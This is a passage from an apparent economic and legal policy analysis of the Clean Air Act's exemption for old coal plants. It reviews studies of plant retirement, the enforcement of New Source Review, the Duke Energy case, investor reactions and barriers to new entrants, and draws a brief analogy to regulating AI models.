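The equation assumes that without the exemption, coal plants would have produced the same total electricity, with newer boilers making up any shortfall. Bialek and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, since coal would have become more expensive and lost business to other fuels. They also count only sulfur dioxide, although replacing old boilers would have reduced other pollutants.

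They looked separately at whether the electricity scrubbers consume, which leaves a plant with less to sell, could explain the heavier use. After allowing for age and size, exempt boilers delivered only a fraction of a percentage point more of their output to the grid. That is too little to explain hundreds of additional hours a year, so most of the advantage must have come from other costs.

### Changes between the 2022 and 2025 versions

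The published estimates differ considerably from those in the working paper.

| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in yearly chance of retiring | 1.5 points (84 percent) | 2.4 points (60 percent) |
| Extra hours of operation a year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Yearly damage from sulfur dioxide | Up to $65 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |

The 2.4-point fall in the yearly retirement rate is larger than the 1.5-point fall but smaller in percentage terms, because the baseline rates differ. The 1.5-point fall is 84 percent of a rate of about 1.8 percent, while the 2.4-point fall is 60 percent of a rate of 4 percent. The two versions must therefore differ in the boilers or years they cover, or in the rate they use for comparison.

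The change in the damage figure is much harder to explain. The abstract of the article by Bialek and colleagues gives the new total without comparing it with the old one. The estimated effects on retirement and hours both grew, so they cannot explain a lower total. A later reference year would not fully explain it either. The $65 billion was for 1998, when the exemption's effect on emissions was greatest, but the working paper's figure for 2017 was still slightly above $10 billion, four times the highest published value.

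Bialek and colleagues estimated that the exemption added about 1.5 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998, a little under a third of what these boilers emitted. To estimate the total harm, they multiplied the tons in each county by the estimated harm from one additional ton there under 2011 conditions. They caution in a footnote that this method tends to overstate the total, because the harm from one more ton differs from the average harm per ton across a very large change in emissions.

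The earlier version's result works out at roughly $43,000 a ton. The published study's total of $2.5 billion would mean less than $1,700 a ton if the tonnage were unchanged, or fewer than 60,000 tons added by the exemption if the value per ton were unchanged. The 2025 figure is the one to use, but a reduction by a factor of 26 between versions is a good reason to treat any dollar estimate of the harm with caution. The estimates of lifetimes and hours do not depend on what a ton of pollution costs society.

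In the working paper, grandfathering had a smaller effect on the use of large boilers, which already ran most of the time and had few hours left to add. For a small boiler with no other sulfur limits, the estimated effect fell by nearly half when the economists included plants owned by states and cities. They suggest that public owners may have different objectives, or that those boilers were harder to classify correctly.

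Exempt boilers ran about 1,000 extra hours a year until around 2010, after which the effect was no longer statistically significant. The exemption's effect on retirement persisted but became much less stable. By then, lower natural gas prices had made competing plants cheaper to run and the government had announced new environmental rules, so an exemption from one rule was evidently worth less to old plants.

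### Other studies of power plants

In a 2011 study, the economist Garth Heutel modelled how owners decide whether to scrap a boiler and how far to cut its emissions, as the boiler wears out and profits fluctuate. He estimated the model using data on fossil-fuel boilers, then simulated how owners would respond to different policies. He studied the first federal standards for new plants, not the stricter rules that followed the 1977 amendments. According to a summary by Bialek and colleagues, he found that the exemption from those first standards increased both the survival of old boilers and their emissions.

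A simulation of this kind can evaluate rules that no government has tried, which a comparison of actual boilers cannot do. It can also show how scrapping and pollution control affect each other over many years. But its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about how owners make decisions, a particular concern for utilities that could pass their costs on to customers.

Two older studies are often cited as evidence that the exemption delayed retirement. Maloney and Brady (1988) and Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) both found that power plant equipment was older where environmental regulation was stricter. They measured strictness by how much a state's air quality agency spent. Spending is a poor measure of the difference between the rules for old and new plants, because an agency with a large budget may be strict with both. Causation could also run the other way, if states with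 many old, dirty plants had to spend more on cleaning up their air.

Nelson and his co-authors found no correlation between the age of the equipment and its emission rate. If that holds, keeping old plants open would not by itself have added much pollution. The result fits Joskow and Schmalensee's finding that coal plants' fuel efficiency stopped improving in the 1970s, but it seems to conflict with the higher emission rates that Bialek and colleagues observed at exempt boilers. Nelson's and Bialek's findings could both be true, because new boilers with scrubbers were much cleaner than old ones, while among boilers without scrubbers the fuel and the state's rules may have mattered more than age.

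Stanton (1993) found that plants under either set of federal standards for new plants were used less than exempt ones. The result agrees with the 2025 estimate and comes from a period when many exempt plants were still fairly young. It does not show whether owners also postponed closure.

All of these studies cover only the United States, where Congress set the basic distinction between old and new plants. Comparing countries provides more variation, because governments differ in how much stricter they are with new plants. Coysh, Johnstone and co-authors (2020) found that coal plants retired at a significantly greater age in countries where this difference was larger. This makes it less likely that the whole effect came from some peculiarity of US law or the American coal industry. However, countries also differ in fuel supplies, growth in demand, state ownership and many other things that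 influence when plants close. A government might also choose lenient rules for old plants because it expects to depend on them for a long time.

### Evidence that the effect was small or absent

Some studies found that grandfathering had little or no effect on plant lifetimes. *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a study by the consulting firm Synapse for the national association of state utility regulators, estimated what would have happened if every US coal plant had to meet standards comparable to those for new plants. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions would have fallen by roughly 75 percent, and existing plants would have spent about $9 billion more a year on pollution controls, but few coal units would have retired. By this estimate, the exemption mainly let plants pollute more and did little to keep them open.

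The Synapse estimate, made before gas prices fell, projects how owners would have responded, whereas the Bialek study uses observed retirements. An owner who would have paid for a scrubber in 1998 might have found the plant unprofitable by 2012, in which case universal standards would have caused few closures at first and more later. Even so, the two studies differ on how much the exemption prolonged plants' lives, and the statistical evidence is weakest there. Both find that the exemption allowed much higher emissions.

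Levinson (1999) tested whether such exemptions slowed replacement in commercial printing and paint manufacturing, where existing facilities also escaped stricter rules for new ones. He found no significant relationship between the exemptions and the age of the facilities. This result does not prove that the effect was zero, since a modest one can be hard to detect, but it counts against the idea that every exemption noticeably slows replacement. One plausible explanation is that controls in those industries cost less, relative to the value of a new facility, than a scrubber costs a power plant, in which case the theory predicts a weak effect.

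In *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938–1994* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Clay, Jha and co-authors found that the 1970 Act reduced the power industry's output and productivity, with the losses concentrated in the oldest plants. If the old plants had been free of regulation in practice, one would expect the losses to be concentrated in newer plants instead.

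The finding is compatible with the 2025 estimates because the two studies make different comparisons. Clay and co-authors compare how old plants fared with how they would have fared if Congress had not passed the Act, while Bialek and colleagues compare it with how they would have fared if they had also had to meet the rules for new plants. An old plant could lose output because of the Act and still run more than it would have with a scrubber. The periods also barely overlap, since the data on hours in the Bialek study begin in 1995. The long-run study does rule out the assumption that the Act placed no burden on exempt plants.

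### The dispute over the role of the states

That result bears on a disagreement about how much the exemption mattered. *Struggling for Air*, a 2016 book by Revesz and Lienke, treats it as the main reason that old coal plants went on polluting for so long. Oren replies that this overstates the exemption's role, because state plans were supposed to bind the old plants and the failure lay largely in how those plans worked.

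Ohio's experience can support either side. An early plan for the state set a limit of 1.6 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu, only a third above the federal limit of 1.2 pounds for new plants. If it had taken effect, the federal exemption would have been worth fairly little there. In 1973 Ohio's utilities persuaded a federal appeals court to strike the plan down on procedural grounds. The court ordered EPA to hold another hearing, but the governor withdrew the plan first. A year later the state proposed a far weaker plan, which would have let the Beckjord power station keep emitting at its uncontrolled level of 4.8 pounds. A state review board rejected that plan too, again on procedural grounds.

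Oren sees the episode as a failure of the state system, which could have put a meaningful limit in place. Revesz and Lienke can answer that a direct federal limit would have left less to state governments, which utilities could resist more easily. Companies could also have challenged a federal limit in court, so nobody can be sure how much faster it would have worked.

The statistical work offers some support for Oren, although Revesz co-wrote it. Besides a smaller bias under strict state sulfur rules, Bialek and colleagues found in the 2022 version an even clearer difference between areas that met federal air quality standards and areas that did not. For a small exempt boiler with no other sulfur limits, the exemption increased the chance of surviving another year by about 3.2 percentage points in areas that met the standards. In areas that failed them, the estimate was 4.9 points lower,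 which more than cancels the increase. The extra running time was about 2,530 hours a year in areas that met the standards and about 630 in areas that failed them.

The effect was weaker in areas with poor air, although theory might have suggested the opposite. Permit terms for new plants were toughest in those areas, which should have made an old plant there especially valuable. Bialek and colleagues offer several possible reasons. States may have put more pressure on the dirtiest boilers in ways that the data on sulfur limits do not capture. Public attention may have been greater where the air was bad, and some owners may have cut emissions voluntarily to avoid regulators' attention. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

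No regression can divide the blame between Congress and the states as the dispute seems to require, because the estimated effect of the exemption depends on what the states actually did. The study also lacks important evidence on this question because it leaves out four states, including Ohio, where the struggle over the state plan was long.

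## Evidence from enforcing the rule on modified plants

Owners could lose the exemption by modifying a plant, so the exemption's value over the following decades depended on how EPA and the courts interpreted the modification rule. A ban on new AI models that exempted deployed ones would need a similar rule, because developers can keep improving a model after release.

### The two steps of the rule

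Congress defined a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a source, if the change increases the source's emissions of any pollutant or adds a new one. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioners*, a 2006 filing in the litigation over Duke Energy's coal plants, explains how EPA applies this definition. The agency first decides whether the owner has made a physical or operational change and, if so, whether the change increases emissions.

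Taken literally, the first step would cover almost any repair, because even a new pipe changes a plant physically. EPA therefore wrote two exclusions into its regulations. Running a plant for more hours or at a higher rate does not by itself count as a change, and neither does "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". EPA originally set no numerical threshold for what was routine. According to *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* (Flatt and Connolly, 2005), permitting officials judged each project by its nature, purpose, extent and cost. They considered, for instance, whether the work replaced entire units or extended the plant's useful life.

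The second step, deciding whether emissions increase, works differently under each programme. Under the NSPS, emissions count as increased if the unit can emit more per hour at full capacity than it could before the work. Under NSR, officials compare average emissions in tons per year over two representative years before the work with the emissions they expect afterwards, and disregard any increase below a set threshold.

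Suppose a worn-out boiler emits 2 tons of sulfur dioxide an hour but breaks down so often that it runs only 4,000 hours a year. With new tubes, it can run 6,000 hours. Its hourly rate stays the same, so the NSPS do not apply. But its yearly emissions rise from 8,000 tons to 12,000, which is a large increase under NSR. Much of the work that keeps an old plant going likewise makes it more reliable without raising its hourly emissions.

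The owner needs a permit before starting work, so the yearly test relies on a forecast. EPA's 1980 regulations assumed that a unit that had not begun normal operations would run at maximum capacity, and the agency applied this assumption to the renovated boilers at Port Washington. Under that assumption, nearly any project at a plant that ran only part of the time would have counted as an increase. The appeals court rejected the forecast in 1990, although it agreed with EPA that the renovation was not routine.

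In 1992 EPA adopted an emissions forecast for utilities based on how much they were likely to use the unit, and excluded increases caused by growing demand for electricity. An owner could now argue that a rebuilt plant was running longer because customers wanted more power, not because it had new parts.

Hsu describes how an owner could replace most of a plant's working parts over the years without losing the exemption. Tearing down the plant and building another would clearly bring the new one under the rules for new plants. But replacing the boiler tubes one year and the turbine blades a few years later might not trigger those rules, if each job passed as routine or appeared to add no emissions.

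Courts disagreed about which projects were routine. In a case against Ohio Edison, the court gave weight to the fact that the company had recorded the work as a capital expense. The trial court in the Duke case looked at what was common in the industry, while a court hearing a case against Alabama Power relied on EPA's policies and past practice. Judging by what is common in the industry has the odd effect of making the rebuilding of old plants more "routine" as more owners do it.

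### Duke Energy's rebuilt units

Duke's 30 coal-fired units, at eight plants in North and South Carolina, had all entered service between 1940 and 1975. A Duke representative told state regulators that historically, units as old and worn as some of these "would be retired and scrapped", according to Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back*.

Duke instead began what it called a Plant Modernization Program. Each boiler contained thousands of steel tubes arranged in sets. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned 29 of these sets so that the units would last longer and could run more hours each day, often spending several times a unit's original cost. Unit 4 at the Buck plant had been in "cold shutdown" for more than a decade when Duke returned it to commercial operation in 1995, after spending about $17 million on it. Much of this account comes from Duke's opponents,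 who drew partly on the company's own documents.

Duke did the work without NSR permits. The federal government sued in 2000, and three environmental groups joined the case. The plaintiffs conceded that none of the projects had raised a unit's maximum hourly emissions. They argued only that Duke should have expected the rebuilt units to run more. The district court ruled for Duke. It reasoned that EPA's regulations do not treat longer hours as a change, so any comparison must assume the same hours before and after the work. An appeals court also ruled for Duke, but for a different reason. It held that EPA had to measure increases the same way for the two programmes because Congress had given both the same definition of a modification.

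The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on April 2, 2007, after only the environmental groups had asked it to hear the case. Justice David Souter's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, holds that EPA may interpret the same definition differently in programmes with different purposes. The NSR regulations set their thresholds in tons per year and base emissions on actual operating hours, so the Court concluded that they could not be read as setting an hourly test. The exclusion for longer hours therefore protects an owner who runs an unchanged plant more, but not one who rebuilds the plant to make the extra hours possible.

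The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Duke had broken the law. Duke could still try to argue there that EPA had been inconsistent and was retroactively attacking 20 years of accepted practice. Under Duke's reading of the rule, an owner could have brought a closed unit back into service without an NSR permit as long as its hourly emissions were no higher than before.

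### Enforcement before and after 1999

EPA made little use of the modification rule for about two decades. According to the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, the agency preferred to negotiate informally with each owner and raised few objections as old plants stayed open. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov 2007) counts only one prominent enforcement action before 1998, over the Port Washington plant.

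In 1996 EPA was still proposing to reduce New Source Review's burden on industry. In 1998 it announced that utilities appeared to be making substantial changes to their plants without reporting them, and it questioned the exclusion for growth in demand. It also asked boiler manufacturers for information about every coal-fired unit above 25 megawatts built since 1930.

On November 3, 1999, the Justice Department announced lawsuits against seven utilities over work at 24 plants. An administrative order against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, covered seven more. By the end of 2000 the campaign had reached 46 plants. Some of the alleged violations were 15 to 20 years old. A utility that lost might have to install modern controls or close the plant, and it faced penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation, or about $100 million over ten years.

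The companies said they were stunned. They argued that EPA had radically redefined routine maintenance by objecting when they replaced boiler tubes and turbine blades with similar parts. EPA answered that it had not changed the rule and that the projects had increased the plants' capacity and extended their lives. Many of the companies eventually settled. Hsu reports that by early 2006, nine large electricity companies had agreed to install pollution controls worth a total of $3.9 billion. Strict enforcement could therefore bring controls to exempt plants, though two decades late.

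Under President George W. Bush, EPA began loosening the rule while the Justice Department continued to pursue the lawsuits. In December 2002 the agency changed how owners calculate an emissions increase. In August 2003 it issued the Equipment Replacement Provision. This would have treated replacing components with identical or equivalent ones as routine if the work cost no more than 20 percent of the unit's replacement value, even if emissions rose. An owner could have spent more than the price of a new unit on six projects at 17 percent each without any of them counting as a modification. Flatt and Connolly point out that in the only systematic analysis EPA cited, most routine work at power plants cost less than 5 percent.

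New York and other states sued, and a federal appeals court put the provision on hold. In March 2006 the court struck it down because the law covers "any physical change" and so does not allow such a broad exception. In an article published that spring, Hsu had expected the policy to last. The provision never took effect, but owners had known since late 2002 that EPA was willing to relax enforcement.

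### The rule in 2026

Officials still decide case by case whether work is routine, and the federal NSR test still measures yearly emissions. A rule for deciding whether modifications trigger review has survived a challenge from environmental groups, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

The U.S. Congress' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, a House bill, would revise the test so that a change counts as a modification only if it increases the maximum hourly emission rate. Duke had argued for this test, and in 2005 EPA proposed a similar one for future work at power plants. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the bill would also exclude projects aimed at reliability, efficiency or safety. New boiler tubes that let an old unit run longer could easily qualify as a reliability project. A House committee approved the bill 28 to 23 in January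 2026 and formally reported it in April, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2025).

EPA's own actions in 2026 have had less effect on the sulfur rules for old plants. In May, EPA (2026) proposed to let companies start some construction before getting an NSR permit. According to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026), this would cover only activities that emit nothing and would not change the requirements for polluting equipment. In September, EPA (2026) repealed a carbon-capture-based standard for existing coal units that undergo a large modification. This gives owners of old plants one less reason to avoid a major overhaul, but the NSR requirements on sulfur dioxide remain.

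### How owners responded to enforcement

EPA's change of course in 1998 let economists study the modification rule's effects when owners expected enforcement. Keohane and colleagues studied 249 coal plants with at least one unit built before 1971. They first used each plant's record up to 1997 to estimate how likely the government was to sue over it. The risk was higher for plants that were older, belonged to larger companies, had received more investment or had increased their emissions. The harm per ton of a plant's pollution made no significant difference.

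They then followed monthly sulfur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the plants in the first phase of the Acid Rain Program, which were the oldest and dirtiest. From October 1998, as word of the coming lawsuits spread, emissions fell most at the plants most likely to be sued. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk, or about 28 percentage points, was associated with a 10 percent cut in emissions. A plant that was almost certain to face a lawsuit cut its emissions by about a third. Plants that the government did sue emitted 18 percent less after the announcement than before October 1998. Emissions changed little at the median plant, which had a 7 percent risk.

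This is good evidence that the threat caused the cuts. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between plants and for events that affected all of them in a given month, and the researchers found no such pattern when they repeated the test for 1997, before the threat existed. The cuts also seem to have helped owners avoid lawsuits. But owners cut emissions partly by switching to coal with less sulfur and probably also by running the plants less. Unlike installing a scrubber, these were steps they could reverse once the threat had passed.

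Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. Their 2006 draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describes an early version of the analysis. They compared plants with and without scrubbers before, during and after the period of strict enforcement, which they dated from 1998 to 2002. The modification rule posed little risk to plants with scrubbers because they already had the most expensive equipment that the rule could require.

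The draft used financial records from 329 coal plants between 1988 and 2004. In one version of the analysis, capital spending during the enforcement period was 6.1 percent lower at plants without scrubbers, relative to plants with them. The plants without scrubbers appeared to catch up after 2002. This estimate is fragile. The simplest version found no significant effect, and its estimate had the opposite sign. Plants with scrubbers were newer and larger, and investment in the two groups followed different trends before 1998. The trends matched only when the economists left out plants in the first phase of the Acid Rain Program.

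The draft's result for fuel efficiency is more precise. The economists used hourly records from nearly 900 generating units between 1996 and 2004, and could rule out even a 1 percent increase in the fuel that vulnerable units burned per kilowatt-hour. Spending on operations and maintenance did not clearly fall.

Bushnell and Wolfram's finding on emissions seems to conflict with the cuts that Keohane and colleagues observed, probably because the two studies compare different plants. Keohane and colleagues looked at the dirtiest plants and gave most weight to those at greatest risk of a lawsuit. An average over all plants without scrubbers includes many whose owners had little reason to fear a lawsuit, so it could miss a response at a minority of plants.

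Outside the power industry, List, McHone and Millimet (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them. According to Bushnell and Wolfram's draft, the study covered factories in New York State between 1980 and 1990 and compared areas that met federal air quality standards with areas that did not, where NSR requirements were usually more expensive. Factories in areas that failed the standards were less likely to be modified, but the rule did little to speed up the closure of dirty plants.

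This suggests that owners responded to the rule by leaving old plants as they were. It is weaker evidence than a sudden change in enforcement would provide, because areas with poor air also differ in their industries, economies and the other rules that factories face. But the result fits Bushnell and Wolfram's finding on investment, and it comes from a period when EPA did little to enforce the rule against power plants.

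### Useful upgrades and endless renewal

A rule strict enough to cover Duke's rebuilding can also discourage improvements that would reduce pollution. In 2000 Detroit Edison planned to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have made two generating units more reliable and fuel-efficient. An EPA regional administrator ruled that the replacement would be a major modification.

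The ruling is less perverse than it may seem, because a more efficient plant costs less to run and its owner therefore has reason to use it more. If new blades reduced the coal burned per unit of electricity by 4 percent and the plant then produced 10 percent more electricity, its yearly emissions would rise by about 5.6 percent. Whether total pollution rose would depend on which other plants then ran less. Detroit Edison eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level. Critics said that such limits wasted part of the benefit and discouraged similar projects, but the compromise still allowed the company to burn less coal for the same output.

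The Bush administration based its case for a looser rule on projects like this one. In a June 2002 report to the president, EPA concluded that NSR discouraged some efficiency improvements because they were worth less to the company than the cost of adding pollution controls or avoiding an emissions increase. An owner who must install a scrubber to fit better turbine blades may keep the old blades, and the public then gets neither the scrubber nor the better blades. Gattuso (2002), in *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, similarly wrote that since 1996 EPA had been applying the strict rules to insignificant changes, including some that made plants safer or more efficient.

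Nash and Revesz accept that the looser policy encourages some desirable modernization, but reply that it also discourages some that would otherwise happen. For example, a strict rule requires the owner of a plant that needs a major overhaul to add modern controls or replace the plant, while a loose rule lets the owner overhaul it without adding controls. They also fault the administration for ignoring how its policy would interact with other parts of the Clean Air Act.

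The balance depends on how many owners are in each position and how much their choices affect emissions. Suppose new blades would cut a plant's emissions by 5 percent and a scrubber would cut them by 90 percent. If a looser rule led the owners of 17 identical plants to install the blades but let the owner of one more avoid installing a scrubber, total emissions would be higher than under the strict rule.

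The evidence from 1998 to 2002 suggests that strict enforcement did less damage to efficiency than its critics feared. The National Coal Council had called NSR "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units", yet the vulnerable units did not become measurably less efficient. Five years may be too short a test, since owners can postpone upgrades for a while without much effect. The data also cannot rule out that owners would have made improvements under a looser rule. It is harder to estimate how much modernization a loose rule prevents. The settlements show that strict enforcement led to new controls, but not how many other owners would have replaced their plants if they had expected strict enforcement from the start.

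Hsu thinks both sides were arguing about the wrong question. He writes that any line between old and new plants will cause controversy and litigation because so much money is at stake. A numerical threshold is clearer than a case-by-case test, but he expected owners to divide their upgrades into pieces that stayed below the 20 percent threshold. Shavell's model of spending thresholds predicts the same behaviour. In Hsu's view, the industry had always wanted strict review for new competitors and freedom to rebuild its own plants, and the 2003 rule would have given it both.

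## Evidence on profits and barriers to new entrants

Owners' profits from the exemption are less well documented than how long they kept their plants running. Most published figures estimate what pollution controls would have cost, which is not the same as profit because owners may have to pass the savings on to customers. A saved cost is a scarcity rent only if the rule also raises the price. The best evidence on scarcity rents comes from the cement industry.

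### The cost advantage of one boiler

Hsu reasons that if a full set of controls adds $150 million to the price of a new 600-megawatt plant, exempting an old plant creates an asset worth at least that much. Hsu infers this value from equipment prices, not from what anyone paid for an exempt plant.

A yearly figure is easier to compare with a plant's other costs. Take a 300-megawatt boiler that runs 6,000 hours a year and so produces 1.8 million megawatt-hours. Assume that the cost of controls is proportional to capacity and that the owner spreads it over 20 years at 8 percent interest. Each dollar of capital then costs about 10 cents a year:

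0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.102

Another assumption is that a scrubber's operating cost rises in proportion to the boiler's capacity, based on EPA's 2003 estimate of $0.8 million to $2 million a year for a 100-megawatt boiler. The cost of controls on an old plant is Bumpers's figure of $500 million for 600 megawatts.

| | Controls built into a new plant | Controls added to an old plant |
|---|---|---|
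| Capital cost for 300 megawatts | $75 million | $250 million |
| Capital cost per year | $7.6 million | $25.5 million |
| Operating cost per year | $2.4–6 million | $2.4–6 million |
| Total per year | $10–14 million | $28–31 million |
| Total per megawatt-hour | $5.60–7.60 | $15.50–17.50 |

The exempt owner's advantage over a newcomer is therefore $10 million to $14 million a year. If new coal plants set the market price, this is also roughly the scarcity rent. Without the exemption, the owner would have to spend $28 million to $31 million to keep the boiler open.

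These figures are rough because they combine estimates from different years without adjusting for inflation, and the capital costs cover more than a scrubber. The figures also leave out what exempt owners spent on meeting state sulfur limits and, from 1995, on federal pollution permits. But an old boiler may not have 20 years left. Over 10 years, the capital cost of the retrofit alone would be $37 million a year.

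The retrofit figure can also overstate what the exemption was worth, because an owner who lost the exemption could close the boiler instead of installing a scrubber. If the boiler earned $10 million a year more than it cost to run, the exemption would be worth at most $10 million a year, no matter how much the scrubber cost.

### Share prices and the 2000 election

In 2008 the economists Ian Lange and Joshua Linn used share prices to estimate what the modification rule cost owners. Before the 2000 presidential election, investors expected George W. Bush to interpret the rule more narrowly, and so more leniently, than Al Gore. Lange and Linn concluded from the changes in share prices that investors expected the average boiler to be worth $38 million more under Bush.

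Such studies, called event studies, first subtract the part of a share price change that market-wide movements explain, then adjust for what investors already expected. Suppose a utility with ten old boilers gains $190 million in value, relative to the market, as the chance of a Bush victory rises from 50 percent to certainty. The share price already reflected half of the benefit, so the full difference between the two candidates is worth $380 million to the utility, or $38 million a boiler.

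The method improves on adding up equipment costs because it leaves out any saving that would go to customers. Share prices reflect only what investors expect shareholders to keep. But the estimate measures only the value of looser enforcement. Under Gore, an owner who left a boiler unmodified would still have been exempt from the federal limits on new plants, so the whole exemption could have been worth much more than $38 million a boiler.

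The election also changed what investors expected from many other policies. *Are Policy Platforms Capitalized into Equity Prices?* followed the shares of 70 companies that stood to gain under one candidate or the other, and found that those favoured by Bush's platform were worth 3 percent more under him. Owners of coal plants had reasons to prefer Bush besides NSR, such as the prospect of weaker limits on mercury. Comparing utilities with many old boilers to those with few would not fully isolate the effect of NSR, because other rules on coal would affect the same companies.

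*Do EPA Defendants Prefer Republicans?* (Hughes 2006) provides more direct evidence about enforcement. It found that Bush's election was associated with a 3 percent rise in the shares of companies that EPA was suing, a gain not seen at similar companies without pending lawsuits. Hughes put the total gain at about $100 billion, which implies that the defendants were worth more than $3 trillion. Power companies could have accounted for only a small part of that, so the result concerns environmental enforcement in general.

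The cost of losing an NSR lawsuit is a rough check on the $38 million. Keohane and colleagues put the cost of the required controls at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars per plant, and one utility, Cinergy, agreed to spend $1.4 billion on controls. The plants that Bialek and colleagues studied had about three boilers each, so $38 million a boiler comes to about $110 million a plant. That is a plausible cost of losing, but the government sued over only 44 of the 249 plants in the Keohane study, or 18 percent. Even if losing cost $300 million a plant, an 18 percent risk would mean an expected cost of only about $53 million. Investors must have expected Gore to sue over many more plants, highly valued the freedom to make repairs, or been reacting partly to other policies.

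Investors did not get everything they expected, because the administration's most generous change to the modification rule never took effect and the lawsuits continued. The $38 million is therefore only a forecast of profits. Lange and Linn also calculated that using the boilers more would add 19 million tons of sulfur dioxide emissions over their lifetimes, assuming that gas plants, which emit almost no sulfur, would otherwise have produced the electricity.

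### Price regulation and who received the saving

For most of the exemption's history, a typical US utility was a monopoly, and a state commission set its rates based on its operating costs and investments. A utility that did not install a scrubber could not charge customers for one, so they paid less than they otherwise would have. In the example of the 300-megawatt boiler, customers could have received most or all of the $28 million to $31 million a year.

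The commissions did not automatically pass every cost and saving on to customers. Hsu warns that a commission might refuse to let a utility recover the cost of new controls. Rates also stayed fixed between reviews, so a utility that cut its costs could keep the savings until the next review. How owners and customers shared the gain therefore depended on the state and the period.

In June 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act that differed considerably from what people had expected. In *The Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, Knittel and Kahn examined 35 companies that owned the plants due to face the new sulfur rules first, and found that their shares did not noticeably fall. Investors may have expected customers to pay for compliance, but they may also have thought the rules would be cheap to meet or doubted that Congress would pass them.

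Price regulation matters even more for the claim that the exemption protected incumbents from competition. A monopoly utility that needed more power usually built the next plant itself, so the strict rules for new plants made its own expansion more expensive and often kept out no rivals. Real competition between power producers came later. Several states opened their markets in the late 1990s, but others, including the Carolinas, where Duke rebuilt its old units, kept regulated monopolies.

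Where markets did open, the owner of an exempt plant could sell at the market price and keep the difference between that price and the plant's costs. But by then the competing plants were mostly gas-fired. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan 2003) quotes the legal scholar Arnold Reitze as writing that new plants almost always used gas turbines because they were cheaper to build, more efficient and much cleaner. A gas plant needs no scrubber, so the sulfur rule for new coal plants did not set the price at which newcomers would enter. The exempt owner still avoided the cost of a scrubber, but the rule did not necessarily raise the price the owner received.

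The claim that exempt coal plants earned large scarcity rents therefore rests mostly on theory. The exemption did save the plants money, probably a large amount, and investors appear to have valued lenient enforcement. But none of these estimates shows that the exemption raised electricity prices by keeping competitors out.

### Where companies opened new factories

Evidence on entry is better in manufacturing. Becker and Henderson's *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000) used records of individual factories from 1963 to 1992. It relied on EPA's classification of every county, each year since 1978, by whether its air meets the federal standards. In a county that fails, new plants face the strictest permit terms, while existing plants at most have to make affordable improvements. The paper found that failing the ozone standard reduced the number of new plants in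 polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent.

Their working paper, *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (1997), describes the method in more detail and covers makers of organic chemicals, metal containers, plastics and wood furniture. The economists compared each county with itself over time. Simply comparing clean and polluted counties would be misleading, since many counties are polluted because factories have always found them attractive. The reduction was greatest in organic chemicals, the industry with the largest plants.

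The timing of the decline in plant openings makes it more likely that regulation caused it. State inspectors dealt with large plants first and reached small ones years later. In three of the four industries, openings by multi-plant firms fell one census period, or about five years, before openings by single-plant firms. In the fourth, furniture, both declines began together, but the decline among single-plant firms was weaker at first.

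These results cover barriers to new plants in particular places, not the total number of new plants. Some of the missing factories opened in cleaner counties instead. If a product is cheap to ship, a factory in a clean county can still compete with an old one in a polluted county, so the old plant gains little protection. The rules also favoured some newcomers over others, and small firms often escaped regulation. Multi-plant companies opened 106 metal container plants in 1967–72 but 45 in 1987–92, while the number opened by single-plant firms barely changed.

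Plant survival is a more direct test of grandfathering, but the evidence is much weaker. Among organic chemical plants owned by multi-plant companies, the estimated chance of surviving five years was 56 percent for those that opened in 1963–67 and 94 percent for those that opened in 1967–72, just before the rules took hold. It then fell to 48 percent for plants that opened in clean counties in 1972–77. We would expect this pattern if owners held on to exempt plants. But most of the survival estimates were not statistically significant, and the economists called the results disappointing. They nevertheless concluded in the published article that large plants from before regulation did benefit from grandfathering.

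### Cement after 1990

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) comes closest to measuring a scarcity rent. Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers rarely ship it far, and a typical regional market has only about four producers. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required all large plants to obtain operating permits. New plants also had to go through a rigorous environmental certification, which industry sources expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. EPA took more than a decade to finish the industry's new emission limits, so in the meantime the law raised the cost of entering the market but hardly changed the cost of making cement.

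Companies opened 15 cement plants in the decade or so before 1990 and 4 in the nine years after. Closures also fell, from 51 to 6. Ryan built a model in which firms decide whether to enter, expand or leave while anticipating their rivals' choices, and used it to infer the cost of entry from the behaviour he observed. He estimated that the average cost rose by 22 percent, from $183 million to $223 million.

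He then simulated a market with two established firms and two potential newcomers, using the entry costs from before and after 1990. The higher costs cut the time the market had four competitors by 40 percent and raised prices by about 1.4 percent. Because the law made entry harder for rivals, the largest incumbent's profits rose by 6 percent, or $33 million in present value, which is more than its permit would have cost.

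When Ryan started the simulation with no established firms, higher entry costs reduced profits by about $11 million per firm. Every firm had to pay the higher cost, and competition to enter used up the benefit of having fewer rivals. Only companies already in the market when the rule took effect gained from it.

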